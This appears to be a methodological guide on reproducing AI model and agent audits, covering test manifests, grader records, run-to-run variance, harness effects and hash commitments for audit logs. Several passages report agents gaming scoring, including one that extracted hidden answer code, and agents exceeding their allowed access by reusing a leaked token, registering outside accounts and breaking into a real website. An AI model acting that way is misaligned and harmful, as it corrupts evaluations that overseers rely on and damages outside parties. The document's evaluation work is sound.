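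Providers can retire a model with less notice than it takes to publish a study. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would withdraw the preview of GPT-4.5 from its API, and did so three months later. Resale services may give no notice. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of these services, 4 of which had closed by the time they wrote their paper.

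In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it technically possible to rerun a test later, but Anthropic would have to give the auditor access. With an open model, anyone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the test at any time.

An auditor of a closed model should therefore look up its retirement date before starting and arrange for a second party to rerun the audit while the snapshot is still available. She should also collect reference answers to knowledge-boundary questions. If a reseller later claims to offer the retired model, those answers may be her only reference for checking the claim.

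## What a reproducible test unit contains

To rerun an audit before the provider retires the model snapshot, a second party needs everything the result depended on. A test unit is a package containing all of this, including the test items, settings, software, grader and records. Few testers publish one. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) cites a review of 24 AI benchmarks, 17 of which came without easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their published results.

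### The claim and the items

The unit starts with the claim, stated in a sentence or two that name the endpoint, the kind of request, the behaviour and the dates. Without these details, a second auditor can't tell whether her result contradicts the first one. For example, "The model helps with fraud" could describe a single bad reply or a rate of bad replies, and it could refer to the API or the chat product.

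The unit also contains all the test items in full and an account of how the auditor chose them. Without this account, readers can't tell whether a 10% failure rate describes ordinary requests or ones the auditor kept because they had produced failures in a pilot.

Providing the test items themselves is more reliable than providing instructions for rebuilding them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, on three models and compared the results item by item with HELM's official records. For one test, they followed the official instructions and got none of the original items, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows in the source file and different rows were selected.

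### The request and its settings

The unit should include the exact body of every request, without the API key. A template isn't enough, because the harness may add a system prompt or a default setting when it fills the template in.

The auditor records the model name she requested, the name the API returned and the company that sold her access. If she used an alias, she also records which model it pointed to. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) does this for both of its aliases. One of them, gemini-flash-latest, pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash throughout the study in July 2026 and may later point to another model.

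The API route used to reach a model can matter as much as the model's name. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models check citations. Its software can reach Claude models through Anthropic's API or OpenRouter, and the paper specifies that its published results came through OpenRouter. The software requested temperature 0 from every endpoint that accepted the setting, but OpenRouter ignores that setting for some Claude models, so a reader who didn't know the route could misjudge the temperature.

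Without the region and dates, nobody can later check whether a fault that the provider discloses, like Anthropic's in 2025, overlapped with the test.

A tester should list every setting she sent and any that were unavailable. A blank next to "temperature" could mean she used the default, the API rejected the setting, or she forgot to write it down. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) ran most of its tests at temperature 0, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected sampling settings, and the study retried some requests to another model at 1.0. It stored these exceptions with the individual responses, so a reader can remove the affected responses and recalculate the results.

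Most published results lack this information. Batzner and colleagues collected results for 22,235 models in 31 reporting formats. On average, only 23% of the results in each format included the temperature. Of all the results combined, 98% did not identify the service or platform that ran the model.

The unit must also record how many repeats the auditor sent per item and when, because ten repeats within a minute may all reach the same faulty server.

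### The harness and the grader

Two harnesses can produce very different scores with the same model and the same questions. Researchers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the open model LLaMA 65B on the general knowledge test MMLU, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. The unit should therefore contain the harness code and the exact version of every software package it uses. It should also state the retry rule separately, because a harness that retries after every empty reply could turn some filtered requests into answered ones and lower the refusal rate.

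The auditor includes the grader's rubric, model version and settings, along with the human labels she used to check the grader. She should take the version from the request log, because a results file can be wrong. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), some results files named the default grader although the researchers had selected a different one. Their request logs showed that Gemini 3.7 Flash had done the grading, so they corrected the grader's name in the files, and no scores changed. Without those logs, a second auditor would have regraded the responses with the wrong model.

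### Responses, errors and exclusions

The raw responses matter more than the scores, because a score can hide why a model failed. In another HELM test, the official records gave the open model Pythia zero on every item, but the stored replies were empty. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, it wrote answers, most of them wrong, and scored a little above zero. The official zeros came from a fault in the serving software, but anyone with only the scores would have attributed them to a lack of ability.

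Timeouts, filtered requests and written refusals need separate counts. If the auditor drops everything that isn't a normal reply, she removes many of the refusals she wanted to measure. Duplicates also need a stated rule, because without one a tester could keep whichever result suited her. The main log of *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) has 4,310 rows, of which 4 are failed attempts. Sixteen of the 4,306 successful attempts were duplicates. The researchers kept the last success in each case, which left the 4,290 results they had planned.

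Every exclusion should have a reason, and preferably a rule that the auditor wrote before seeing the results. The analysis code should compute every number in the report from the stored responses and grades. *The Test Oracle Problem* stores every model call in one file, from which others can recalculate all the reported figures without paying for new requests.

Finally, the unit includes the criteria for a successful rerun. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends setting margins in advance, for example within two standard deviations of the reported mean, with similar limits on how many individual verdicts may change. If the first auditor sets no margin, each side can choose one after seeing the new result.

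### A manifest for a 200-item audit

A manifest is a short file at the front of the unit that lists its contents and the main facts about the test. The one below is from an invented audit of an invented model. The auditor wanted to know how often the endpoint complies with requests for help with fraud, such as writing an email that impersonates a bank.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 5 to 9 October 2026, the endpoint complied with 10% of requests for help with fraud (single requests in English, no system prompt) |
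| Auditor's interests | No payment or free credits from the provider |
| Plan | In a time-stamped repository since 28 September; one deviation: a higher limit on reply length, because pilot replies broke off |
| Items | Version 1.0.0; a random 200 of 1,000 requests, each based on a different public fraud report; selection script and seed in the unit |
| Request bodies | All 2,031 attempts, in full |
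| Model | Requested and returned: example-model-2026-08-14, a snapshot; access direct from the developer |
| Region and dates | European endpoint; time of every request in UTC |
| Settings sent | Reasoning effort: medium; maximum length: 4,000 tokens; tools: none |
| Settings unavailable | Temperature (fixed at 1.0), top_p, top_k, seed, log-probabilities |
| Repeats | 10 per item, two on each of five days |
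| Harness | Code version 4f1c2ab; list of exact package versions; up to five retries after a timeout or server error, none after any other result |
| Grader | Open model with downloadable weights; rubric version 1.2; human labels for 300 responses |
| Results | 200 complied; 1,400 refused in words; 250 stopped by the output filter; 150 rejected by the input filter |
| Errors | 31 timeouts, all followed by a successful retry |
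| Exclusions | None |
| Analysis | One script; 95% interval 9.2% to 10.8% for these items, 6.7% to 13.3% for similar requests |
| Rerun criterion | Same items, 10 repeats; consistent if the 95% interval for the average difference lies within 3 points of zero on both sides |

From the results row, a reader can also calculate the compliance rate among requests that the model answered in full. The filters stopped 400 of the 2,000 requests, and the model complied with 12.5% of the remaining 1,600. The 10% rate is the right figure for a claim about the endpoint, but a developer thinking of removing the filters would want the 12.5% rate.

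The auditor should also keep the partial text of the 250 replies that the output filter stopped, because some may contain a usable scam email that reached the customer before the filter acted.

### Regrading, rerunning and replicating the example

A second auditor begins with the stored files, which she can check for free. She runs the analysis script on the stored grades and should get exactly 200 compliant responses out of 2,000. If she gets a different number, the package is incomplete, her software versions are different, or the published figure came from another script. She can resolve the discrepancy with the first auditor before anyone debates the model's behavior.

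Then she grades the responses again with the same grader and rubric. A few verdicts may change, because graders aren't perfectly consistent. If the count goes from 200 to 320, she probably has a different version of the grader or the rubric. She also has a person label a sample. The person might count some replies as compliant that the grader didn't, such as those that open with a refusal and then explain how the scam works. That disagreement would be about the definition of compliance or the grader's accuracy, not about whether the endpoint has changed.

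In December, she reruns the test by sending the same 200 requests ten times each. Suppose the compliance rate is now 6%. The average difference is 4 points, with an interval of roughly 1.2 points on either side, so the rerun is inconsistent with the original. She first rules out causes on her own side by grading both sets of responses with one grader and comparing the request bodies, the returned model names and the package versions.

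If those match, the separate counts may show where the endpoint changed. Suppose the December results were 120 compliant replies, 1,400 refusals in words, 330 replies stopped by the output filter and 150 requests rejected by the input filter. The output filter stopped 80 more replies and 80 fewer were compliant, which suggests that the provider improved that filter and did not change the model. She can test this by checking whether the newly stopped replies belong to items that previously got compliant replies.

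To replicate the finding, she draws 200 new requests from the 800 that the first auditor didn't use. Suppose the model complies with 16% of them, 6 points more than the first auditor found. Chance could explain a difference of only about 5 points between two sets of items. Either the original items drew fewer compliant replies than is typical of the pool, despite being chosen at random, or the endpoint changed between October and December. To find out which, she can rerun the old items on the same days as the new ones. If the old items still give 10%, the items explain the difference, but if they also give 16%, the endpoint has changed.

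The 3-point margin in the manifest works only for reruns. The first auditor's estimate for similar requests was uncertain by 3.3 points, so no replication could meet that margin, however many items it used. An auditor who expects others to replicate a finding should use more items at the start or set a wider margin for replications.

### Published guidance

Several organisations have published guidance on what evaluators should record, and the most detailed is the best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, the provider, all the settings and an identifier for the exact version of the code. Evaluators should also label each run as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, so that nobody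 confuses them later. They should record the settings they tried and dropped, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

The network's members limited the document to automated tests that use existing items and mostly measure what a model can do. They left out red-teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave), tests of AI agents, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). They also left out writing new items and interpreting results. Many outside audits consist of this excluded work. The fraud audit is a refusal test, which the document excludes even when it is automated. It also measures a propensity and uses new items.

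The advice on records suits a refusal audit just as well, but some of the other advice doesn't. The document suggests that evaluators looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals. In a refusal audit, that would change the behavior the auditor is measuring. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

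The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing automated benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's structure but recommends changes to all three of its parts, mainly so that evaluators measure reliability as well as accuracy. The researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per task as one setting among many. If two models have the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones each time, and only repeated runs show this difference. A company can plan around the first model's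 weaknesses much more easily. The draft advises evaluators to consider reporting item-level results and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for any serious safety evaluation. They had used transcripts of customer-service agents to find incorrect charges and refunds that the accuracy scores didn't reveal.

NIST has started to cover some of what these two documents leave out. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 NIST draft that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a November draft on studies of how much AI helps people with a task.

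*What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, treats openness as the default. It says evaluators should report their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. The post also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need the details of a weakness to fix it. An auditor can follow this by preparing a public version of her test unit and a fuller one for trusted bodies and the developer.

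### Registering the plan in advance

An auditor who decides how to grade borderline replies after seeing the results can shift the failure rate toward the result she prefers, perhaps without noticing. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this with preregistration. They put their plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, so readers can compare the plan with what they did. The network defines preregistration as best practice in its glossary but doesn't include it in its steps for running an evaluation.

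Carro and colleagues make it the centre of their protocol, which has six phases:

1. Set out the purpose of the evaluation and its technical objectives.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and any further checks.
6. Draw conclusions, and register a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

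An auditor who doesn't want the provider to prepare for the test can keep the plan private until publication. The auditor can also depart from the plan, as long as the report explains each change. The manifest, for example, shows that the auditor raised the limit on reply length because pilot replies broke off, so a reader can judge whether that was reasonable. Unlike the network's document, PREP-Eval applies to red-teaming and other tests of behaviour.

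Registration protects an API audit less well than it protects a drug trial. A trial takes months and involves hospitals, while an auditor can send 2,000 requests in an afternoon, look at the results and register a plan that evening as if testing had not begun. To guard against this, Carro and colleagues suggest that reviewers comment on the plan before testing begins. If the reviewers require even small changes, an auditor who has already collected her data can't easily comply. It is also unclear how well the protocol works in practice, because five of the paper's six examples apply it to studies that others had already finished and the sixth is hypothetical.

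### What existing tools record

Evaluation software can produce much of a test unit automatically. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, logs every run. Each log includes the task, the model, the settings, the token counts, and the input, output, target and score of every item, according to UK AISI's *eval logs*. Batzner and colleagues' account of the format shows that the logs also include software package versions and the reason each reply ended. A log can't contain information the software never received, such as how the auditor chose the items, why she excluded a response, or what she would accept as a successful rerun.

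Inspect can also regrade a stored log. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that new scores go next to the old ones by default, and that a second mode replaces the old scores. An auditor should use the default, because the purpose of regrading is to compare the two sets. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes other commands that can remove items from a finished log's results or score them as empty attempts. In the fraud audit, a grader might read an empty attempt as a refusal, so scoring failed requests as empty attempts could make the endpoint look safer.

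Regrading someone else's log used to carry a security risk, because the command could import a file listed in the log as its grader and run code that the second auditor hadn't read. UK AISI has removed this behaviour, so auditors should use a current version of the tool.

Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, groups ready-made tests into cookbooks. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists one each for hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. The sample command in the foundation's *Run benchmark tests* sets a system prompt and names the endpoint openai-gpt35-turbo. That name doesn't identify a model snapshot, so an auditor who publishes such a command should also publish the endpoint's full configuration and the metadata that the API returned.

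Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, is a shared format for results from many sources, including Inspect. It requires only a few fields, such as who produced the result, the evaluation software, the model and the score. The sampling settings, the date of the run and the individual responses are optional so that the format can include older results, most of which would fail a stricter standard. A valid record can therefore lack most of the information needed to rerun the test.

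The format has a single error field for refusals, timeouts and API errors, so an auditor who studies refusals needs to take extra care to separate her results from technical failures. One of the project's conversion tools also gives an item a score of zero and marks it as incorrect if it finds no numerical score, which would make a missing grade look like a wrong answer. She should keep her original log with any converted version.

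The project's rule for corrections is worth copying. Each correction goes into a new record that links to the accepted one, which stays unedited, so earlier analyses can still be checked against the data they used.

### Keeping published items useful and safe

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that people need to see models' responses to individual items to assess whether a test measures what it is supposed to. The paper introduces an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items to show that publishing such data is feasible. But once items are public, developers' software may collect them as training data. If the fraud endpoint complied with only 2% of the same requests a year after publication, the model might have become safer or might only have learned to refuse those 200 requests.

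Publication can also be dangerous. A criminal would learn little from a list of fraud requests, but the 200 compliant replies include finished scam emails. In an audit about weapons, even the test items may be hazardous, and a collection of working jailbreaks would show readers how to attack the model. In such cases, the Canadian post recommends publishing a description of how the evaluators built and checked the items, perhaps with harmless examples, and giving the full set only to vetted recipients.

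An auditor who withholds all her test items avoids most of this, but outsiders then can't rerun the test or judge whether the items were fair. The items aren't completely secret either, because sending them to a hosted model gives the provider a copy, and she then depends on the provider's promises about storage and training.

The auditor could publish a random sample, say 40 of the 200 items, and keep the other 160 private. Readers can then judge the quality of the items, and the sample can also be used to test for leakage. If the model improves much more on the public items than on the private ones in a later rerun, it has probably learned the public ones. With ten repeats per item, a gap of more than about 3 points would be hard to explain by chance. The sample has to be random because the gap would be weak evidence of leakage if the auditor had published only her mildest requests.

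A small gap between scores on the published and withheld items wouldn't rule out leakage, because developers can use the published items to generate similar ones for training, which would raise both scores. ISED therefore expects the risk to fall substantially only when evaluators withhold a large proportion of the items. Evaluators still disagree about how large that proportion should be.

Another approach is to publish a program that writes new items, for example by combining types of fraud, victims and styles of request. Anyone can then replicate the audit with items that have never been public. But a developer can also run the program and train on thousands of its items. The items may also be less varied than they look, like Qiu's mathematics problems built from templates. Small changes in wording can have a large effect, as Angell and colleagues found with paraphrases of harmful requests,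 so two batches from one program may differ in difficulty. The auditor should publish results for several batches to show how much the failure rate varies between them.

A trusted third party can hold the full set and run it for others. NIST began such a program in July 2026. As MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports, organisations can give NIST a dataset and receive measurements of how leading models perform on it, and NIST promises that nobody will train a model on the data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle images as well as text. The initial phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it would be of little use yet to someone auditing refusals.

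Companies also keep sets for this purpose. Scale AI holds the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed with NIST's AI centre and ran on about 30 models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Outsiders have to trust a keeper's competence and independence, and a keeper that sells services to AI developers has a conflict of interest. When a keeper tests a hosted model, the provider still receives the items, just as it does when an auditor runs the test. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's centre began work with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

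For the fraud audit, the auditor could publish 40 randomly chosen requests with their responses, after removing the usable parts of the scam emails, and give the other 160 to a university that agrees to run them when asked. The university could also hold the 800 unused requests from the pool, which would be enough for four replications of 200 requests each that no provider has seen.

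## Repeating audits of AI agents

In the fraud audit, every test ended after one request and one reply. But the model in an AI agent receives a task, chooses an action such as searching a folder or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action, often dozens of times. The harness, the software around the model, carries out each action and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

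A small difference early in an agent's run can affect everything after it. The tools, websites and files the agent uses can also change between the original audit and the rerun, even if the model stays the same.

### How identical runs come apart

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs in which Qwen3 32B, an open model, had to add a feature to the web framework Django. Both runs used temperature 0, and the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, read more of the surrounding code and completed the task.

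Runs often split even earlier. For another model, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Temperature 0 turns off random sampling, but rounding differences can still change a token.

After two runs of an agent diverge, an auditor can no longer compare them call by call. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, repeated customer-service episodes with a hosted model, using the same seed and a temperature of 1.0. Of the 56 calls in the repeats, 52 came after the run had diverged from the original. The other four requests matched the originals byte for byte, but all four replies differed. On a serving path the researchers controlled, all 34 calls and both complete episodes were identical.

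The test made only four comparisons, from three different requests. If the comparisons were independent, a service that reproduced half of its replies would still fail all four about 6% of the time. The result also doesn't show why the replies differed. The model came from a third party through a proxy, and something along that route may have discarded the seed without returning an error. No reply carried a system fingerprint, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't rule this out.

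### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 500 software-repair tasks ten times with each of three models, in two harnesses and at two temperatures, totaling 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and it was no lower at temperature 0. With that much variation, testers need about nine runs of all 500 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents, and 36 runs per agent to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

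Few outside auditors have 500 agent tasks. With 50 tasks whose results vary as much between runs, the standard deviation of the overall score would be about 4.7 points. If two auditors each ran the 50 tasks once, their scores could differ by 13 points by chance. If each auditor ran every task five times and averaged the results, that difference would fall to about 6 points.

An agent's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent built on GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of tasks in each of six runs, but it solved 32.7% of them at least once. *AgentLens* (2026) picked a model that was likely to vary and ran it five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

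The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

An AI agent can score very differently each time it attempts the same task. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, so a table showing only each model's best run would have put it level with Claude Opus.

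Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, whose 165 research tasks involve the live web, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 if the model accepted that setting. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

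(2p − 1)².

An agent's consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. An average of 0.87 therefore means that roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results, and an average of 0.55 means that 47% to 70% did. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. For example, the least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80.

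Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which includes robustness and how well agents predict their own success, improved only slightly. They also found that agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. A mismatch between the actions in a rerun and those in the original log is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model has changed.

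The study's first version used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times out of five. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it. An auditor who has stored the outcome of every run can fix an error like this without running the agent again.

### Success in any run and success in every run

Any-of-k success, which papers usually write as pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. All-of-k success, or pass^k, is the chance that every one of them does. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the runs are independent, then

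any-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and all-of-k = pᵏ.

With a success rate of 70% and five runs, any-of-k is 99.8% and all-of-k is 17%.

Any-of-k suits claims about capability. One success in five runs shows that an agent can break into a computer network, and a real attacker could keep trying. All-of-k suits claims about dependability, which matters when an agent issues refunds without review and has to get every one right. An agent that drafts refunds for a person to approve can be useful with a lower score.

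The formulas describe a single task, so an auditor can't put a benchmark's average score into them. If an agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks and never at the rest, any-of-5 and all-of-5 are both 70%. She has to run each task several times, estimate both figures for each task and then average them. Bjarnason and colleagues use these estimates for a task with c successes in m runs:

any-of-k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and all-of-k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

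where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. The table shows their results for two open coding models, each in a different harness.

| Model | One run | Any of 5 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If every task had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, its last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%.

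Reports should state k, the number of runs counted per task, because the any-of-k rate (at least one run succeeds) can only rise as k grows, while the all-of-k rate (every run succeeds) can only fall. Auditors also need enough runs to calculate either rate. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents, requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

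### The harness as part of what is tested

The result of an agent audit depends on the harness as well as the model, so auditors should name both when they report it. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the repair tasks in a minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4%, respectively. Devstral-2 therefore looks twice as good as DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness but about equal in R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it.

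OpenAI's playbook for outside testers, from May 2026, recommends a different harness for each of three types of claim.

| Claim | Harness |
|---|---|
| What a system can do at its best | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| How two systems compare | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance |
| How well safeguards resist attack | Whatever supports the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question |

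Testers who use a simple harness can underestimate the best a system can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long interaction so the model can keep working.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its software for coding agents. This is sensible for a claim about OpenAI's models as developers use them, but it could favour those models in a comparison with other companies' models. The playbook doesn't settle how to choose a harness for claims about how an agent tends to behave, such as whether it misleads customers. The auditor could use the customers' harness, just as she would use their temperature setting.

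Comparisons over time should use the same harness. When METR (2026) changed its task set and evaluation software, it re-estimated the results for 14 models, and the figures shifted somewhat.

The harness also limits how long an agent can work. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. In a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI found about 8% that agents solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

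A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Decoder reports that the institute found agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. On a medical benchmark, however, all the models reached their best scores within the standard budget.

OpenAI recommends presenting the success rate as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. An attack that works in 5% of runs and costs $10 per run would cost an average of $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

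### Successes that came from shortcuts

An agent can also get a high score without doing the work, by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. METR summarises each agent's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded the successes that came from shortcuts.

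The choice of rule mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted runs with shortcuts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

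METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. A second auditor could get a very different result from the same runs by using another rule, so the first auditor should publish her rule and mark every run it affected. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often the agent takes shortcuts, so changing the harness could change how often this happens.

Some shortcuts exist because of mistakes in the harness. When Rabanser and colleagues checked their harness, they found the agent could open a file with the correct answers. It could also see the benchmark's name in file paths, and it often went straight to websites that hosted the answers. Other mistakes lowered the scores. The agent failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing.

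### Packaging an agent test

A test unit for an agent needs everything in the general manifest, plus the environment the agent acted in. Auditors can package much of this as a container image, a file that holds the programs, settings and data for an isolated working environment. Every run then starts from a fresh copy.

Resetting the environment before every task makes runs comparable, but real work often builds on what the agent did earlier. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the testers corrected the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. An audit with resets may therefore make an agent look more capable than it would be over weeks of use.

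An auditor may also want to save the environment partway through a run. Suppose she thinks a misleading email caused an agent to leak data. From the log, she can tell only that the leak came after the email. To test whether the email caused it, she can restore the state just before the agent read the email and continue the run several times with the email and several times without it.

The saved state has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by running a fixed script, instead of a model, with simulated tools that failed at random. At each of 24 points, they restored five copies of the environment. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position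 made every copy match the original run, and so did replaying the recorded actions. The final grade never changed, because the script retried each failed action until it worked. An auditor should therefore compare restored copies with the original run, not just with one another.

The auditor also has to decide where tool replies will come from. Recorded replies, such as saved web pages, stay exactly the same, but they cover only the requests that the original agent made. In the experiment with the hosted model, most calls soon differed from the original ones, so a recording of those episodes would almost immediately have lacked the replies needed. A simulated service, such as a booking system for an invented airline, can also answer new requests. If a language model plays the customer, the auditor needs to fix and record that model's version too.

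Simulated services are tidier than real ones, so an agent may look more dependable in a test than it would be in real use. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were generally more consistent in simulated customer-service tasks than in tasks on the live web, although the tasks also differed in other ways. An auditor can make a simulation harder by adding faults. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and separately changed field names and date formats. Most models coped well, but the tests didn't include larger changes, such as a reorganised database.

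Live internet access is the most realistic option and the hardest to repeat, because nobody can restore the web as it was on the day of the test. It can also harm outsiders. OpenAI (2026) described a test in which the UK institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as real attackers do. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In a test by the security company Irregular, a configuration error gave the models internet access they weren't supposed to have. The invented target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Before testing, auditors should check that the environment is isolated and choose target names that can't lead to real sites.

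The unit should set limits on tokens, actions and retries. Token limits are easier to reproduce than time limits, because an agent gets less done per minute when the provider's servers are busy. Any limit makes the test less realistic, since a determined user can go past it. Reporting the success rate at several limits reduces this problem.

A full action log contains every model request and reply, every tool call and its result, and every change to a file, with times. Logging barely reduces realism if the agent can't see it, but the agent may behave differently if it sees signs of a test. Logs can contain working attacks or, if the agent used live services, private data, so the auditor may have to publish an edited version. With the complete log, a second auditor can look for shortcuts the agent took that the first auditor missed.

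## Proving that audit records are genuine

The provider in the fraud audit might deny that its model wrote one of the 200 compliant replies, a finished email impersonating a bank. The auditor could have invented or edited the email, or picked the worst of many attempts. A reader of the report might instead worry that the provider recognised the auditor's account and gave it a more careful model than the public gets.

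Sending the request again settles neither dispute. The new reply will probably have different wording even if everyone is honest, and a provider that recognised the auditor once can do so again. The auditor's log doesn't settle them either, because it's a text file she could have typed herself. Several methods can make the log harder to dispute, and they differ mainly in cost and how much help they need from the provider.

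### Hashes published in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called its hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. An auditor can therefore publish the hash of a file now and the file itself later, and anyone can check that she hasn't changed it in between. In the fraud audit, this would take three steps:

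1. **Commit.** On 28 September the auditor publishes the hash of a file that contains her 1,000 requests, the rubric and the analysis script. She announces that a public lottery draw on 4 October will supply the seed for choosing 200 of the requests.
2. **Test.** She runs the audit from 5 to 9 October and publishes the hash of each day's log that evening.
3. **Reveal.** She publishes the files with her report. Readers compute the hashes and compare them with the earlier ones.

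The lottery draw prevents the auditor from trying seeds after a pilot until one gives her the items she wants. The manifest would have allowed this because she chose the seed herself.

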